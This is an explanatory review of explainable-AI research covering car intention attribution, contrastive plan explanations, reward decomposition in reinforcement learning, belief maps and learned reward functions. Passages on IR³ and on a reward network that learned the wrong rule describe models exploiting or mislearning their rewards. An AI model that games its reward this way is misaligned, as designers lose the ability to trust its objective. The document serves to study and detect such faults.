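The method could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and predicted that the car would fulfil such intentions in 92.0% of cases. It attributed an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time. Such an explanation could help someone find a fault, because it can include a purpose that the designers never wanted. But a car with a high probability of driving past stop signs may be failing to see them rather than trying to ignore them.

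The method can also name only purposes that are on the list. In one recording, another vehicle cuts in without signalling and the car brakes. Avoiding a collision was not on the list, so when the researchers asked why the car would brake, the method's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, because it had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues recognise that the likely reason was missing and plan to add such desires. The delivery robot's designers left the vase out of its utility function, whereas here the omission is in the explainer and could make sensible driving look like a mistake.

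Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, returns to this scene and gives a better answer, that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. Montese also addresses a weakness in the definition of intention, which combines what the car tends to choose with what its surroundings make possible. To separate the two, Montese proposes calculating a "potential intention", the highest probability of fulfilling a desire that the car could reach if it chose every action for that purpose. Suppose the actual probability of letting a pedestrian cross is 0.3. If the potential is also 0.3, the car is doing all it can, but if the potential is 0.9, the car could usually let the pedestrian cross and tends to do something else.

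Montese is also working on how to explain a car's priorities when it has several goals. In the intended explanation, the car first aimed to change lanes and stay safe, then prioritised safety over the lane change when it detected the other vehicle. Besides naming a goal, this explanation identifies the one the car gave up for it. A passenger would still not know how likely a collision had to be before the car abandoned the lane change.

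## Planning robots that compare their plan with the one the user expected

A passenger who knows that a car put safety before a lane change still does not know how much delay the car would accept to avoid a given risk. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a robot whose explanations include such figures. The robot drives through a building to a destination and tries to limit travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, which is highest in private areas. Driving at full speed saves time but risks hitting obstacles.

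The robot's planner chooses the plan with the lowest weighted sum of expected costs,

C = k₁ × time + k₂ × collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness,

where every weight k is positive. Minimising C is the same as maximising a utility of −C. Every plan that the planner considers reaches the destination, so, as with the book robot's two routes, the goal cannot explain the choice.

### Alternatives that improve one cost

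The robot explains its plan by describing alternatives that it rejected. It finds them like this:

1. It takes one cost, such as travel time, and sets a target below the current plan's value.
2. Among the plans that meet the target, it looks for the one with the lowest weighted sum of the other costs. Travel time keeps only a small weight in this search.
3. It reports how much time the alternative would save and how much worse it would be on the other costs.
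4. It does the same for collisions and intrusiveness.

If the target is only just below the current value, the alternative may be almost the same plan, and the user learns little from it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the planner aim for a large improvement and accept a smaller one if necessary. If no plan improves on the current value, the robot says so, for example by reporting that its route is already the least intrusive.

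The robot's explanations follow a template. The robot names an improvement it could make ("I could"), lists the drawbacks ("However"), and says that the improvement is not worth them ("I decided not to do that because"). It gives each amount in a unit that people understand, such as minutes or expected collisions. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, so the robot counts the places where it would be somewhat or very intrusive.

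Suppose the robot's plan takes 15 minutes with 0.2 expected collisions, and an equally intrusive alternative takes 10 minutes with 0.6. The robot would say that it could arrive 5 minutes sooner, but that this would add 0.4 expected collisions and is not worth it. One collision must therefore count for more than 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 minutes in the robot's utility function. A user who thinks a collision is only as bad as a 10-minute delay would score the robot's plan at 15 + 2 = 17 minutes and the alternative at 10 + 6 = 16, and so can tell that the robot is too cautious for them without seeing its weights.

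### Could people tell when the robot had the wrong priorities?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a mismatch between the robot's objective and their own. They recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 for every second of travel time, and judged whether each of three robot plans, on different maps, was the best available by those priorities. The robot had planned with the participant's priorities in half of the scenarios and with randomly chosen ones in the rest.

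A control group of 49 people saw the plan on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 saw the same information and between one and three alternatives with explanations. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The coefficients of the paper's statistical model imply the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

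| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than guessing when the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were about as confident as when it had the right ones. Explanations raised their confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers found no significant difference in how much explanations helped in the two cases, so the model uses the same effect for both.

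This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because each question had a correct answer. The control group had no explanation, so the study does not directly compare explaining by utilities with explaining by goals. But everyone already knew the robot's goal, as the users of the kitchen robot did.

Even with explanations, people facing a robot with the wrong priorities were wrong about a quarter of the time. This may be because the robot uses its own weights to balance the costs it is not trying to improve. If it gives too little weight to intrusiveness, the faster route it offers may run through private offices when a slightly slower one would avoid them. A user could reject every alternative on the list and still prefer a plan that is not on it.

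The participants also had an easier task than the parcel robot's owner, because their priorities covered the same three costs as the robot's and could differ only in the weights.

### Turning the user's foil into a second plan

Users often have their own alternative in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, asked 15 people what they wanted to know about plans in three settings. Of the 168 questions, 157 were why-questions. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a certain action rather than leaving it out.

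To answer such questions, Krarup and colleagues turn the foil into a constraint and run the planner again. In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to put two pallets on the right shelves. The planner has Jerry deliver both, which takes 20.003 units of time. A user asks why Tom does not load the second pallet, since he passes it early on. The system then does the following:

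1. It adds a new fact to the planning problem, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", which is false at the start and becomes true only if Tom performs that action.
2. It adds this fact to the goal, so that every valid plan must include the action.
3. It runs the same planner on the new problem. Tom now delivers the second pallet, and the plan takes 23.502 units.
4. It shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and the differences highlighted.

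The system adds the foil to the problem as a temporary goal, then compares costs to explain why the planner did not choose it. If the user had asked why an action was in the plan, the system would have forbidden that action instead.

The second plan can also help the user find a fault. If it has a lower cost than the original, the planner failed to find the best plan by its own standard, as happened in several of the researchers' tests. In one logistics problem, forcing the planner to replace one action with another reduced the plan's cost by about 85, from 256. If the second plan has a higher cost but the user still prefers it, the planner probably scores plans differently from the user.

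Some foils produce silly plans. When a user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, which neither pallet needs, the planner adds that action and changes little else, giving a plan cost of 23.004. Krarup and colleagues devised a stricter constraint requiring the action to contribute to a goal. To meet it, the planner had Tom put a pallet on shelf 4 and pick it up again on the way to its real destination, which raised the cost to 29.003. A user who sees only that the cost is nine units higher than the original plan's might wrongly conclude that using shelf 4 is always a bad idea.

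Twenty volunteers tried the system on the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans with highlighted differences and costs, and ten saw them without highlighting. Median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. One participant wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", which two plans and their total costs do not provide.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2024), Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues go further towards such an argument. Their program also enforces the user's foil, but it penalises other changes so that the second solution stays close to the first. In one example, people share a storage depot that is too small for all their belongings. Alice asks why her bed is not in it. The program finds that it could fit her bed, worth 2 units of utility to her, by removing Bob's,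 worth 4 to him. A short explanation would give only the net loss of 2 units, while a full one would list both beds and their values.

Zehtabi and colleagues gave 207 computer science students solutions that were deliberately bad for them in four settings, including the depot. The students then read a short explanation, a full explanation, or the apology "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". For seating plans and vehicle routes, they were significantly more satisfied with full explanations than short ones. In the depot setting, their average desire to complain was 4.32 out of 5 before any explanation. Afterwards, it was 2.97 among those who read the full explanation and 4.11 among those who read the apology.

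Neither this study nor Winikoff's study of pancakes and drones tested whether people could recognise a bad objective. But if the program had undervalued Alice's bed, the full explanation would at least have included the figure she needed to dispute.

### The trolley problem as a planning task

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extends the method so that users can ask about the ethics of a plan. Its main example is the trolley problem from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person.

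The planning model contains three statements that can be true or false: five people will die, one person will die, and the task is done. The formal goal is only "done", and both actions achieve it, so "Because my goal was to be done" would be a true explanation of either choice.

The model also assigns utilities to the facts. The death of the five is worth −5 and their survival +5, while the death of the one is worth −1 and that person's survival +1. "Done" and both actions are worth 0. The final states therefore have these utilities:

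- Refraining: −5 + 1 = −4
- Pulling the lever: 5 − 1 = +4

The comparison separates two plans that the goal treats as equal. But whether it explains the planner's choice depends on which ethical principle the planner follows. Krarup and colleagues wrote formal versions of three principles:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Refrain | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No reachable final state has higher utility | No | Yes |
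| Duty-based | It contains no inherently bad action | Yes | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | It does not cause anything bad that is true at the end | Yes | No |

On the duty-based principle, both plans are permissible because both actions have a utility of 0 in the model, whatever they lead to. If the designers had given pulling the lever a negative utility, it would have been impermissible even though it saves four more lives. On the do-no-harm principle, refraining is permissible because the five people were already going to die and the plan does not cause their deaths. Pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the other person's death.

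A planner that follows the do-no-harm principle refrains, although refraining has a utility of −4 and pulling has a utility of +4. Explaining the choice by saying "It had higher utility" would therefore be false. The true explanation is that refraining causes no death, a condition that a plan either meets or doesn't. The system enforces the principle by adding to the goal the condition that every bad fact must either be false at the end or not have been caused by the plan. The extended goal distinguishes the plans, unlike "done", because only refraining meets it.

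The system enforces the duty-based principle by deleting all inherently bad actions from the model. For the utilitarian principle, it tries to reach each possible final state in turn, starting with the highest utility. The best state, in which everyone survives, is worth +6, but no plan leads to it. The next best is worth +4, and pulling the lever leads to it.

### Asking the planner about its ethics

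Suppose a railway conductor uses a planner that follows the do-no-harm principle and recommends not pulling the lever. The conductor asks why it didn't recommend pulling it. The system adds the constraints that the plan must include pulling the lever and must cause no harm. No plan satisfies both, so the system drops the no-harm constraint and plans again. It can then explain that only refraining is permissible, because pulling the lever causes one death and refraining does not cause the five deaths.

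The conductor is not convinced and asks the same question under the utilitarian principle. The system now answers that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees and pulls the lever.

The two answers show the conductor that following the planner's principle means giving up four lives. But the second answer describes refraining as permissible under the do-no-harm principle without mentioning that it is impermissible under the utilitarian one. Because the answer applies a different standard to each plan, a hurried reader might think the planner considers both acceptable.

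Krarup and colleagues then tested whether explanations help people work out which principle a robot follows. They recruited 300 people online and analysed 245 responses, after excluding people who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read one explanation of a robot's verdict on the trolley problem. Each principle had a non-contrastive and a contrastive version, making six in total, and 37 to 44 people read each one. The non-contrastive version gave the verdict on pulling the lever and a reason, and the contrastive version added the verdict on refraining.

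Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on a new case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. People who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than did people who had read a duty-based or do-no-harm one (p < 0.0001 for both versions). The utilitarian and duty-based robots had both approved of pulling the lever, so the difference between those two groups' predictions must have come from the robot's reason rather than its verdict.

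The contrastive versions had no significant advantage. Two differences came closest to significance. After the contrastive do-no-harm explanation, people were more inclined to predict correctly that the robot would approve of refraining (p = 0.065). After the contrastive duty-based explanation, they were more inclined to predict that it would approve of neither option (p = 0.07), which is wrong because the robot had just told them that doing nothing is not inherently bad.

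The researchers suggest that people may have inferred the missing half of the non-contrastive explanations. The non-contrastive utilitarian explanation already compared the outcomes by saying that five saved lives are better than one. The study therefore tested whether stating a verdict on the foil helps. It did not test whether a utility comparison is more informative than a goal, and no group read "because my goal was to be done".

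### Finding a useful foil

If a system waits for the user to supply a foil, the user has to think of a good one. As with the parcel robot, users learn little about the planner's weights from a foil that is much worse than the chosen plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web tool with a menu of contrastive questions about plans for systems that combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities. The menu helps users phrase a question, but they still have to decide which action to ask about.

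In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) report a pilot in which people without training often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers therefore used a language model to suggest questions, translate the user's own questions for a planner, and put the planner's answers into ordinary language.

Their planner explains conflicts between goals. Suppose a parent wants to take the children to a match, cook dinner and go shopping, but has no time for both the match and dinner. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to fit in dinner, the planner answers that they would have to cancel the match. This explanation compares the two plans item by item and leaves the user to decide how much each item matters. A parent who values the match at 3 and dinner at 2 will keep the match. The planner doesn't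 have to estimate these values, which avoids the risk of estimating them wrongly.

In the main study, 131 people planned an afternoon with 19 possible goals, each worth a given number of points. The 66 people with the language model scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27, and the 65 who chose questions from a fixed list scored 20.5, which is not a significant difference. The model had suggested about 62% of the questions asked in the language-model group. People in that group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the fixed-list group showed no such pattern. The correlation may arise because more motivated people asked more questions and also planned better.

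The planner can also choose foils to learn about the user. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) includes a method called trade-off probing, in which a travel-planning assistant looks for conditions that the user stated too strictly. Someone who asks for a hotel under $150 might gladly pay $170 for one next to the station. The assistant can show the user up to five pairs of plans and record an exception such as "under $150, or under $170 if it is next to the station". It uses the user's judgements to correct the written objective before acting on it, without anyone having to assign weights to the conditions.

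### Explaining costs in the user's own words

Even a good foil helps only if the planner can interpret it. The warehouse system requires the user and the planner to share names for all actions, facts and objects. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot also needs a designer to link each cost to a word users know. Many agents work with images or the internal values of a neural network, which have no such names.

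*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts from the user's vocabulary instead. In a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, and its plan has a total cost of 20. The user asks why it does not attack the skull. The system explains that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500.

To produce this answer, the system needs a list of concepts from the user, such as "the skull is on the left", and examples of each. It trains a classifier to recognise each concept in the agent's internal states. It then samples many states near the plan and the foil and records the lowest cost of each action when a concept is present. Finally, it looks for a small set of concepts for which these minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan.

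The system can also detect when the user's vocabulary is too small. In a version of the box-pushing game Sokoban, a push has a cost of 10 from pink cells and 1 from other cells. If nobody has supplied the concept of a pink cell, the system may find pushes with a cost of 1 in every group of states it can describe. It then cannot show that the foil has a higher cost, and reports that the list of concepts is incomplete.

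In a study with Sokoban, 16 of 20 students found a concept-based explanation more useful than a list of the exact cost of each step in the alternative plan. The list would have let them check the total but not learn why some pushes cost more than others.

This method can put an unfamiliar cost into familiar words, but it is less suited to finding a cost that the agent lacks. The parcel robot's owner could supply the concept "the vase is broken" and ask why the robot did not take the corridor. The system would look for the fewest concepts that give the corridor a higher cost than the hall, and the extra minutes would be enough. The owner needs to know that breaking the vase adds nothing to the robot's cost, but the explanation would leave out the vase for that reason.

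## Game-playing agents that split a difference in value into parts

A planner like the one for the warehouse robots calculates costs from a written model of its task. Many game-playing agents have no such model and instead use reinforcement learning to estimate an action value, or Q-value, for each possible action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 90.

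The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the explanation "this action had a higher value" is a utility comparison. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. The agent may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and comparing the total Q-values of swerving and not swerving does not show which.

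### One value for each type of reward

Most reward functions already add up several types of reward. One for the video game Dota 2 adds up more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth, but the agent normally receives only the sum. In reward decomposition, it receives each type separately and learns a Q-value for each one. The total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a).

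The agent still chooses by the total. To explain why it took action a rather than action b, it subtracts the Q-values type by type:

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b).

The result is an itemised comparison built from learned predictions.

The parts are accurate only if they all describe the same future behaviour. After each step, the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest total Q-value in the new situation.
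2. For each type, it adds the reward just received to the discounted Q-value of that action.
3. It moves the old estimate for that type towards the result.

They prove that when the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action, each part converges to its correct value for the best policy.

An earlier method, HRA, chooses the best action for each reward type separately in step 1. In a small grid world, an HRA agent standing directly below some treasure walked into a wall until the game ended, without collecting the treasure or any gold. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. HRA calculated the agent's value for gold as if it could still fetch some gold first, and its value for treasure as if it would take the treasure later.

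### The smallest set of reasons

A long list of differences can overwhelm people, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose a lunar lander fires its main engine rather than doing nothing, with these differences in value:

| Reward type | Difference in favour of firing |
|---|---|
| Speed of descent | +9 |
| Distance from the landing pad | +6 |
| Crashing | +2 |
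| Angle | +1 |
| Main-engine fuel | −6 |
| Leg contact with the ground | −4 |
| Side-engine fuel | −1 |
| Total | +7 |

The disadvantages add up to 11, and the explanation gives the smallest set of advantages worth more than that. Speed alone is worth only 9, but speed and distance together are worth 15.

The explanation also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both of those advantages necessary. Without distance, the lander would have only the 9 units for speed. That is enough to outweigh the disadvantage of 6 for main-engine fuel, but not the combined disadvantage of 10 for fuel and leg contact. The explanation therefore lists speed and distance as outweighing fuel and leg contact, and omits the other three types.

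The omitted types include crashing, which a designer might most want to check. The method keeps the largest differences, but an objective can be faulty because a difference is too small, so someone looking for such a fault needs the full list.

### What the parts revealed about a lunar lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues used a standard simulation of a moon landing. Its reward function gives 100 points for a safe landing, subtracts 100 for a crash and subtracts points for using fuel. It also has shaping rewards for speed, angle, leg contact and distance from the pad. Agents that learned with the new method landed safely, but the shaping rewards determined almost all their choices. Even close to the ground, where the researchers thought avoiding a crash should matter most, the minimal explanation was in terms of speed and distance.

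The explanation "My goal was to land safely" would have fitted this behaviour well and given the designers no reason to look further. The itemised comparison gave them a reason to, though it does not prove that the agent undervalued a safe landing. If an agent expects to land safely whichever action it takes, the comparison will show almost no difference between the actions for crashing, however large the penalty. To find out, the designers would need to test the agent where the shaping rewards favour one action and safety favours another.

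The HRA agent never learned to land. It toppled over or flew out of the frame, and its comparison showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. The problem was how HRA learned, since the other agents landed with the same reward function, but a designer might conclude from the comparison that the penalties were too high.

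The parts exposed another error in the same agent. Its estimates for the speed penalty were large positive numbers, although a penalty can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the program that adjusted the neural network. This program had produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates amplified them. They doubt that anyone would have noticed the error from the totals. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends decomposition to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy alongside their values, and uses it to find out why learning fails.

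### Can people read the bars?

People who did not build an agent may find its itemised values harder to use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested itemised values on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each attack before seeing it.

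One group saw nothing else. A second also saw a bar for each of six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's estimates, and a fourth saw both bars and maps. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both bars and maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw only one of the two did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, those who had seen bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the advantage of seeing maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

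The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's predictions that was hard to see in its behaviour, although its reward function was correct. The agent seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no alternative, yet it often expected heavy penalties for harming them even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned its values while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, and its estimates still included those penalties after the exploring stopped. Only eight participants noticed the fault, all of whom had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

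Explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent. At three of the 14 decision points, the group shown both bars and maps was the least accurate and the group shown neither was the most accurate. Some people tried to consider everything on the screen, while those without explanations used simpler and more successful rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy.

Later experiments asked people about the agent's priorities, which is closer to checking its objective. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran one experiment with 127 people, using cars on a simulated highway, and another with 159 people, using agents playing Pacman. Participants judged which of two reward types mattered more to each agent. In both settings, they gave more correct answers with reward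 bars than with videos of the agent's behaviour, but were no more satisfied or confident.

Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, combined the bars with clips of the highway car after the action it chose. In each clip, a red rectangle shows where the car would have been if it had taken its second-best action and then driven as usual. They describe their two experiments more fully in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023).

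The three cars in these experiments earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. One, for example, earned 3, 1 and 8 respectively. Participants saw four scenes for each car and judged which of two rewards it prioritised. The table shows how often they were right.

| Explanation | First experiment (115 people) | Second experiment (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
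| Videos of the car's behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
| Clips with the second-best action | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Clips and bars together | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than clips or bars alone in both experiments. In the second, everyone saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but in the first, each person saw only one kind of explanation. The combination helped most with a car whose two main rewards, for changing lanes and keeping right, tended to occur together.

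Although the combination helped people most, 26 of the 49 participants in the second experiment ranked it last, and 28 ranked the clips first. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the combination gave people too much to take in. The bars may also have been harder to interpret than necessary because the cars learned with HRA, so each bar could reflect rewards that the car would collect only if it pursued nothing else.

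### Equal values, different futures

The clips show what would happen in a simulator, which may differ from what the agent expects. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that in general nobody can work out an agent's expectations from its Q-values after training.

Yau and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes two moves, each up or down. The first move earns nothing. The second earns 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it doesn't. The starting position is worth 2 whichever way the agent goes first, so this value does not show whether the agent expects to end at the top or the bottom. They call this "value ambiguity", and their theorem applies to any task with more than one best policy.

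Splitting the value by reward type does not help if both routes end in the same type of reward. Exact ties may be uncommon in complicated tasks, but Q-values are also averages, so they do not show how likely each outcome is. The book robot's expected loss from rain has the same limitation.

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record more information during training. For each action a in situation s, the agent keeps a "belief map", H(s, a). The map has an entry for every situation x and every action y that the agent could take there. The entry estimates how many times the agent will take action y in situation x, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map by the same rule, adding a visit where the Q-value update adds a reward. The two are then related by

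Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, y] × R(x, y),

where the sum covers every x and y, and R(x, y) is the reward for taking action y in situation x. If the Q-values and the maps all start at zero, the equation is true at the beginning and every update preserves it. The proof does not cover neural networks, which start with random numbers, so for them the map is an approximation.

Such a map can show whether an agent chose badly because of a wrong prediction or a wrong objective. In one experiment, an agent learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games and stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21, so it needed better training data rather than a different reward. Simulating the game would have missed this error, because it would have shown the true chances instead of the agent's estimates.

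Yau and colleagues also tried a game in which a taxi drives around obstacles to a passenger and then to a destination. Early in a trip, the belief map overlays several possible routes, including the way out and the way back. As the taxi proceeds, the routes narrow to the shortest path to its goal.

Yau and colleagues explained why the taxi preferred one action to another by comparing the maps for its best and second-best actions. In one position, the maps showed two equally good routes, a case of value ambiguity. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. Maps this detailed are practical only for small games. For chess, they suggest recording concepts that people use, such as a pinned knight, instead of every position.

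### Splitting a value by time and by event

A Q-value also doesn't show when the agent expects its rewards. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), Towers, Du and colleagues trained an agent to predict its next several rewards one by one. They later tested whether such forecasts reveal an agent's goal in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025).

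For this test, they trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different reward functions. One earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive, while the fourth lost 0.5 for every moment it stayed alive. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent had. When shown a forecast of the next 40 rewards, people were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The forecast mainly helped them identify the fourth agent, which they did 50.5% of the time because only its rewards were negative. For the other three, they did little better than chance.

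A video of the agent acting in a similar situation raised accuracy to 53.0%. Accuracy was 28.7% with descriptions of the agent's next action and 22.5% with saliency maps. People were often overconfident, and those who found an explanation easy to understand were no more accurate.

The forecasts showed the size and timing of each reward, but not what it was for. A bar labelled "dots" would have revealed the answer, so much of what people learn from an itemised comparison must come from its labels.

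In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) break the forecast of an agent's rewards down by event. Their example is a taxi that gains 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off. It loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel, and each move has a one-in-ten chance of failing because of traffic. The method estimates the probability of each event at each future step, then multiplies it by the event's reward. A designer can therefore check the probabilities and rewards separately.

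The taxi refuels first when it has 9 units of fuel, but with 10 it goes straight for the passenger and accepts some risk of running out. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that a designer who wants it to refuel at 10 as well could adjust the penalty for running out.

In another situation, the taxi goes south rather than east because it can then finish the trip sooner and without refuelling. The expected penalties for running out of fuel are similar in both directions, so they nearly cancel when the two actions are compared. But after going south, the taxi has about a one-in-two chance of running out at the sixth step. A designer who saw only the differences could miss this serious risk because both actions share it.

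### Reward types that nobody included

An itemised comparison can reveal several faults in a reward function, because each faulty type of reward has an entry on the list. A type may have too much weight, as the shaping rewards might have had for the lander, or too little. It may have the wrong sign, or reward the agent for something the designers never wanted. The list has no entry for anything the designers left out of the reward function, because the agent never receives a reward for it and so learns no value for it.

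A list can also leave out part of the reward function. The highway cars lost 3 points of reward for a collision, but the researchers showed bars only for the three positive rewards. A reader couldn't use the bars to check whether collisions had enough influence on a car's choices.

Newer tools make the parts easier to use without removing this limit. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to rewrite an agent's reward code so that it returns each part separately. Users can ask why an agent that controls water tanks did not act more cautiously, and the system simulates the alternative and describes the difference. With GPT-4.1, it matched 96.7% of questions to the right explanation tool. But the parts come from the existing code, so the explanation leaves out anything the code omits.

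*Strategy Masking* (2025) describes agents whose reward is split into parts that a user can turn on and off after training. If an itemised comparison shows that an unwanted part decided a choice, the user can turn it off. To add a missing part, the designers would still have to write it and train the agent on it.

*IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function from a model's behaviour and splits it into features found inside a neural network, rather than parts named beforehand. In examples where the model is known to have exploited its reward, it flags features that contribute unusually strongly to the reward, by at least two standard deviations. This can expose an unwanted feature that the designers did not think of. However, someone must first have recognised the examples as exploitation, and the method will not flag a consideration that has no influence on the model.

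Belief maps can reveal such a consideration because they record what the agent expects to happen, whether or not it earns a reward. If the parcel robot had kept them, its map for the hall would include situations with a broken vase, and its map for the corridor would not. Its owner could see this difference and notice that no part of the reward corresponded to it. The maps would show the difference only if the robot's description of the house distinguished a whole vase from a broken one.

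## Learned reward functions explained through pairs of trajectories

The parcel robot's owner was checking whether a manually written utility function left out the vase. Many agents instead learn a reward function from what people do or prefer, because nobody can write down everything that matters in a task such as city driving. The result is often a neural network that turns a situation into a single number and has no named parts to read. Explaining such a network means explaining the objective, so that people can find faults in it before an agent acts on it.

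### How a program infers a reward function

Lee and colleagues' participants watched robots and worked out what they were being rewarded for. A program can do the same with human demonstrations. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, uses an adversarial method, which repeats three steps:

1. It trains an agent on its current guess at the reward function.
2. It compares the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess so that the demonstrations score higher.
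3. It trains the agent on the new guess, which makes the agent's behaviour harder to tell apart from the demonstrations.

Other methods learn from comparisons. A person sees two trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and picks the better one. The program then looks for the reward function that makes the person's choices most probable. In the simplest version, the probability that the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

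e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R is the total reward. If A scores 4 and B scores 2, the probability is about 88%. Scores of 104 and 102 would give the same probability, but this ambiguity is harmless, because the zero point is only a convention.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give an example of a dangerous ambiguity. A self-driving car learns from a driver who always stops when someone is crossing the street with dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own. At least four reward functions fit what the driver did:

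| What the function rewards stopping for | Person with dogs | Dogs alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, ignoring dogs | Yes | No | No |
| People with dogs | Yes | No | No |
| People or dogs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any object | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The driver had the third function in mind, but the car might learn any of them. The explanation "My goal was to let the person cross" would sound right whichever one it learned. More recordings of the same kind would not help. Mahmud and colleagues also found that adding demonstrations or preferences did not always improve the learned reward.

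The program also has to assume how well people pursue what they want. If it assumes that a driver always chooses the action that best serves their goals, and the driver brakes late out of inattention, the program may infer a reward for braking late.

### A reward function that had learned the wrong rule

Someone could look for such faults by training an agent on the learned reward function and watching it. But if the agent behaves badly, it may be unclear whether the reward function is wrong or the agent has failed to learn from a good one. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, therefore examined the reward functions directly. They also expected objectives to be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. For example, a visitor being driven to the airport in a strange city cannot predict each turn, but knows where the car will end up.

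Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent received 1 for covering a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner and 0 otherwise. The training examples were labelled with the correct rewards, which should make learning easier than it would be from people. They then used saliency maps to see which pixels the network relied on. The correct rule requires the picture from before the agent's move to locate the block, but the network relied almost entirely on the picture from after the move.

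They guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules gave the same rewards during training because the agent hides the block by covering it. They tested the guess on situations they made by hand. With no block in the grid, the network gave a reward close to 1. With two blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave about 0. With many blocks, the reward was negative.

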